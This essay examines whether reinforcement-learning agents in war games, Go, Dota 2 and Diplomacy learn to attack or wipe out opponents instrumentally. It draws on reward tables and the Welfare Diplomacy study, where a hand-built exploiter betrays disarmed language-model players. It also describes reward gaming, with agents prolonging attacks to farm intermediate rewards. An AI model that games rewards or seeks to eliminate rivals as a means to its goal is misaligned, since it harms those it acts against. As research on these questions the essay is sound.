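An air-combat simulation offers a better opportunity to look for instrumental attacks. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a separate policy trained for escaping. Its reward was never positive and depended only on surviving and staying within the simulation's boundaries. The fleeing planes could still shoot down enemies, but got no reward for it. If they learned to shoot anyway, the likely reason would be that a destroyed enemy can no longer threaten them. Counting their shots before and after training, with and without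 enemies that pursue them, would test whether agents learn to attack when their reward doesn't include attacking. Counting shots at enemies that had already fired separately from shots at those that had not would also help distinguish self-defence from first strikes.

### What the simulators leave out

None of these simulations has independent allies. The blue units in TigerClaw and Atlatl belong to a single commander or share one score, so sacrificing one of them isn't betrayal.

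The agents also can't negotiate. An Atlatl unit can move, attack or pass, and an OpSim unit can move, halt, fire or call for support. Neither can offer a ceasefire, surrender or warn an enemy to stay away. An agent could try to signal peaceful intentions by holding its fire, but Pass-Agg attacks any neighbouring unit regardless of how that unit has behaved, so training against it can't teach an agent that holding fire sometimes leads an opponent to do the same.

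The scenarios begin after someone has decided to fight. In the StarCraft version of TigerClaw, the agent earns points for advancing and the built-in opponent attacks with all its forces, so a blue unit that fires first starts a battle only in a trivial sense. An agent would face a very different choice in a simulated crisis that could end without fighting. Black and Darken plan a high-level commander that could choose between offensive, defensive, deterrent and preemptive postures, but the designers would supply these options. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024) reports that the hierarchical approach did not improve performance in initial tests.

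Finally, nothing that happens after the last turn affects the reward. OpSim can rank plans by the fuel and ammunition they use, but the learned commander's reward included neither. It also left out whether the surviving force could fight again the next day, and whether a defeated enemy or its allies would retaliate. Researchers could account for some of these factors by linking several battles into a campaign in which losses carry over. They could then train some agents on single battles and others on campaigns, and compare how many units each group sacrifices in the last few turns of a battle.

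## Do agents try to eliminate opponents completely, or do the rules tell them to?

Eliminating an opponent completely is evidence about what an agent has learned only if the agent could have won without doing so. A StarCraft II agent that destroys every enemy building is just doing what the rules require to win. A battle in Atlatl, by contrast, ends after a set number of turns, regardless of what is left on the board.

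### What a win requires

| Game | How a player or team wins | What the loser may still have |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | The opponent loses every building or resigns | Soldiers and workers, and also buildings if it resigned |
| Dota 2 | The team destroys the enemy's main building, the "ancient" | Its heroes and many other buildings |
| Diplomacy | The player controls 18 of the 34 supply centres | Up to 16 centres, shared among the losers |
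| Go | The player has more points at the end | Stones and territory all over the board |

Even when the rules call for destruction, how often an agent finishes off its opponents depends partly on how readily they give up. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 agent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games, but in 3,140 of those wins the human players had abandoned the game.

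The human Diplomacy games that Paquette and colleagues collected provide a baseline. An outright winner left between 2.6 and 3.0 of its six rivals alive on average, depending on which power won. The eliminated powers were mostly the winner's neighbours. When Turkey won, nearby Austria survived 9% of the time and distant England 78%. When England won, Germany survived 16% of the time and Turkey 80%. People seem to eliminate the players whose supply centres they need and leave the others alone.

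Eliminating rivals would suggest something beyond the demands of the game only if an agent did it clearly more often than this. The published results don't allow that comparison. *DipLLM*, for example, sorts games by whether the agent won, held the most centres, survived or was defeated, but does not count the rivals the agent eliminated.

### How the reward changes the best plan

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent can choose between a slow, safe plan and a fast, destructive one.

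| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 95% | 90% |
| Length of the game | 20 turns | 10 turns |
| Margin of victory | 3 points | 12 points |
| Value if only winning counts | **0.95** | 0.90 |
| Value if the reward is the margin | 2.85 | **10.8** |
| Value if each turn's delay cuts the reward by 1% | 0.78 | **0.81** |

The fifth row multiplies the chance of winning by the margin and counts a loss as zero. The last row multiplies the chance of winning by 0.99 once per turn, so plan A is worth 0.95 × 0.99²⁰.

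Small changes to the reward can make plan B the better choice. If a win earns 1 and each point of margin adds a bonus, plan B is better when the bonus exceeds about 0.006 per point. With no bonus, plan B is better if each turn of delay cuts the reward by more than about 0.5%.

Rewarding an agent for its margin of victory encourages it to destroy more than it needs to, but discounting future rewards encourages it to win sooner, which may mean less destruction. For example, a Diplomacy player with 17 centres who needs one more to win would lose time by first eliminating a weak rival on the other side of the map. AlphaStar's designers avoided this issue by not discounting, a choice that Vinyals and colleagues say reflects "the true goal of winning games".

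### Go programs that settle for half a point

Go offers the best evidence on what agents do when only winning counts, because every finished game has a margin. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" rather than the size of its lead. Andy Okun, who reported from the event, wrote that AlphaGo had let Ke Jie get that close. The score therefore doesn't mean that AlphaGo nearly lost.

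One game is little evidence, but other programs behave similarly. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes programs of this kind as choosing poorer moves when they are ahead and often winning by small margins. An agent rewarded only for winning has no reason to take more territory if two moves are equally certain to win, and it will give up any number of points for a slightly safer win. It would also choose a more destructive move if that move were safer.

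Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, tried the opposite reward by training an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor to predict and maximise the difference in score. The program learned through self-play on a small 9 × 9 board. After 1.4 million games, they tested it against a strong amateur, who was also one of the researchers.

The program lost 14 of the 15 games, although it was clearly ahead several times. It played directly and aggressively, and seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result later. In balanced positions, it repeatedly played to increase its lead when it could have won narrowly, and lost as a result. Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that the reward may have caused this behavior.

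Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average of +0.4. Another wins by 30 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of +2. An agent that maximises the average score difference picks the second move, even though it loses 70% of the time.

A program may also overreach because it judges positions badly, and this one was fairly weak. It played SAI, a program trained for winning, and won 48% of its games against a version rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. The researchers also kept a new network only if it won at least 55% of its games against the previous one, so they selected for winning even though they trained for score. Comparing how often equally strong programs trained for score and for winning give up a safe lead would separate the effect of the reward from that of weak play.

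A small reward for winning by a larger margin doesn't necessarily make an agent reckless. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, which is rewarded mainly for winning but also for a better score. The value of extra points levels off, so a small chance of a huge victory can't outweigh a likely win. KataGo's larger networks reached superhuman strength.

### Rewards for destruction in Dota 2

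OpenAI Five's designers wanted it to win, but they also rewarded it for much of the damage it did along the way. Each team in Dota 2 has five heroes, and a hero that dies returns after a while, so no kill is final. These were some of the rewards:

| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
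| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |

A hero could still gain reward overall from a kill, despite the negative reward for killing, because the gold and experience it brought were rewarded separately. If a kill brought 300 gold and 300 experience (invented figures), the killer would receive 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience. The designers subtracted 0.6 because they thought the total would otherwise be too high, not to discourage killing. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so an enemy's death was worth a further 0.2 to each of the five heroes.

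Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play. After half an hour, a barracks was worth about 1.3. If a team could win at that point with four enemy barracks still standing, destroying them first would earn every hero about 5.2, and the team could still collect 5 for winning afterwards. If the delay carried little risk, the reward would favour destroying buildings even when the team didn't need to. The designers do not report whether OpenAI Five ever did this, but if it did, the most likely explanation would be the reward table.

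Discounting made these intermediate rewards even more important. In one smaller training run with the full set of rewards, a reward lost about 63% of its value for every three minutes of delay, so a win ten minutes away was worth less than 0.2, far less than destroying a tower immediately.

The researchers compared this run with one in which only winning and losing counted. That agent learned more slowly, but it consistently beat a program OpenAI had written by hand. Its skill rating reached 155. Random play is rated 0, the hand-written program about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions 254. After watching its games, the researchers thought the agent played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

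This is good evidence that agents learn to fight even when fighting earns no direct reward. It is weaker evidence about whether they try to eliminate opponents completely, because the researchers did not report how many heroes or buildings each agent destroyed. They also discounted future rewards much less in the second run, so that a win ten minutes away kept about 85% of its value. Any difference in destructiveness could come from that change as well as from the missing rewards.

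Rewarding attacks can even give an agent a reason not to finish its opponent. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes agents for a simple real-time strategy game that received a reward of 10 for winning and 1 for every valid attack they ordered. Eleven extra attacks before winning would earn an agent more than the win itself, as long as the delay did not reduce its reward too much. The paper acknowledges that agents can earn more through such intermediate rewards than by winning. A long, one-sided assault would therefore be poor evidence that an agent had learned to seek elimination, because it could be keeping a beaten opponent alive to collect more rewards for attacking.

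### How Diplomacy scores a draw

Many Diplomacy games end without a winner. About 60% of the human games in Paquette and colleagues' collection were draws, and Gray and colleagues note that experienced players often combine to stop anyone from reaching the 18 centres needed to win. How the survivors divide the points therefore matters a great deal, and two scoring systems are common.

Under *draw-size scoring*, all survivors get equal shares. Under *sum-of-squares scoring*, a player with $C_i$ centres gets

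$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2},$$

where the sum covers all the players.

In an invented endgame, four players hold 12, 11, 10 and 1 centres. The leader can capture one more centre before everyone agrees to a draw, either the weakest player's last centre or one from the player with 11.

| Scoring system | Leader's score before the capture | After eliminating the weakest player | After taking a centre from the player with 11 |
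|---|---|---|---|
| Draw-size | 25% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Sum-of-squares | 39.3% | 43.3% | 45.7% |

Draw-size scoring rewards elimination itself, because the same points are split among fewer players. Even survivors who took no part in the attack gain. With sum-of-squares scoring, the leader does better by weakening its strongest rival and letting the weakest one live.

Researchers have trained agents under both kinds of rule. Anthony and colleagues gave the survivors equal shares if a game timed out after about 80 in-game years, while Bakhtin and colleagues used sum-of-squares scoring for both DORA and Diplodocus. If Anthony and colleagues' agents turned out to eliminate more weak players, the scoring rule could be the reason, but so could differences in how the agents learned and how much they imitated people. Training one kind of agent twice, once under each rule, would be a much better test.

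### Diplomacy with a reason to disarm

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed what players are trying to achieve. Their version of the game differs from the standard one in three ways:

- Each winter, players earn one welfare point for every supply centre they hold beyond the number of units they have.
- The game lasts a fixed number of years and does not end when somebody reaches 18 centres.
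- Players try to maximise their own points, and nobody wins outright.

A player with five centres and two units earns three points a year and would earn five by disbanding both units. One player can gain without another losing, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Conquest can still be worthwhile. Suppose five years remain and a player has five centres and no units, which would earn it 25 points by the end. Provided nobody retaliates, it could instead keep two units for two years, use them to take four undefended centres and then disband them. It would then earn about 3 points in each of the first two years and 9 in each of the last three, or 33 in total.

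Mukobi and colleagues proved that the threat of retaliation can keep the peace in a simplified version of Diplomacy with at least six players. Everyone takes one unoccupied centre, then disarms in an agreed year, and all the players attack anyone who cheats. No player can gain by departing from this plan alone unless they disarm two years before the end, when an attacker has time to profit but the others don't have time to punish it. Late betrayal in ordinary Diplomacy has the same cause. Disarming earlier leaves everybody better off, but it requires that the players can organise a joint response.

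The researchers then had language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0, play the full game with negotiation for ten game years at a time. Those two models are far weaker than current ones. The models received the rules and instructions but no training on the game. They captured far fewer centres from each other than in standard Diplomacy, and most of them disarmed over time. GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare, but many of the others, though peaceful, scored no better than players choosing moves at random.

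This peace was easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that began by playing like the others. Once the others had ten units or fewer in total, or three years had passed, it switched to one of Anthony and colleagues' agents, which had learned to conquer in standard no-press Diplomacy. When it held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it went back to disarming and collecting points.

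Even a single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The victims often failed to defend themselves and kept disarming and assuming good intentions long after the attacks had begun. The researchers ran only one game for each choice of exploiters, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The experiment is evidence that the aims players are given strongly affect how much they take from each other. It doesn't show what agents learn from reward, because nobody trained an agent to maximise welfare points. The part of the exploiter that conquers was trained under different rules, and the designers decided when to use it. Mukobi and colleagues first tried instructing language models to exploit the other players, but this worked much less well than using the trained agent. An agent trained from scratch on welfare points might learn to disarm, to raid disarmed neighbours, or to do one and then the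 other. What it learned would probably depend on whether its opponents had learned to punish raids.

### When a surviving rival can recover

An agent rewarded only for winning could still learn to eliminate its opponents completely, because a surviving rival may rebuild and prevent it from winning. This is the strongest reason to expect such behaviour outside games whose rules require it.

Suppose an agent is close to winning and has a badly weakened rival. Using invented figures, say the agent has a 95% chance of winning if the rival stays weak and a 60% chance if it recovers. Finishing the rival off first removes the risk of recovery but takes units away from other fronts, which leaves the agent with a 92% chance. If $r$ is the probability that the rival recovers, leaving it alone gives the agent a chance of $0.95 - 0.35r$.

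| Chance that the rival recovers | Agent's chance if it leaves the rival alone | Agent's chance if it eliminates the rival first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | **95%** | 92% |
| 5% | **93.3%** | 92% |
| 10% | 91.5% | **92%** |
| 20% | 88% | **92%** |

The agent should eliminate the rival whenever the chance of recovery is above about 9%. The reward is the same in every row.

In Diplomacy, an agent also has reasons to keep a weak rival alive. The rival may help contain a stronger player, and hunting it down may leave the agent exposed elsewhere. Recovery is also easier to prevent than in StarCraft, because a rival that has lost all its home centres can't build new units unless it retakes one.

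This allows a fairly simple check on existing games. An agent that eliminates rivals because they might recover should take their home centres first, and stop pursuing a survivor that can no longer build. An agent responding to draw-size scoring should still try to eliminate that survivor, which would otherwise share the draw. Researchers would have to allow for the fact that an agent may take centres simply to reach 18.

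A proper experiment would keep the reward and the victory condition fixed and vary only the chance of recovery. Agents could start from random networks, with no human games to imitate, and earn 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, without discounting. Depending on the rules, a player reduced to its last base could rebuild quickly, slowly or not at all. The last base should be worth nothing towards victory, so that an agent would have no reason to take it except to prevent a recovery. Researchers would train several agents under each set of rules and count how often they destroyed a beaten rival's last base when they could have gone straight for the win. If elimination became more common as recovery became easier, the agents would have learned it as a means of winning. If they eliminated rivals just as often when recovery was impossible, the cause would have to be something else, such as a habit that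 training had never corrected.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. Leibo and colleagues came fairly close with their apple game, where agents fired at each other more when a hit kept the victim away for longer. But the victim always came back at full strength, so no agent could permanently eliminate another. The experiment also did not vary how dangerous a weakened rival would become if left alone.
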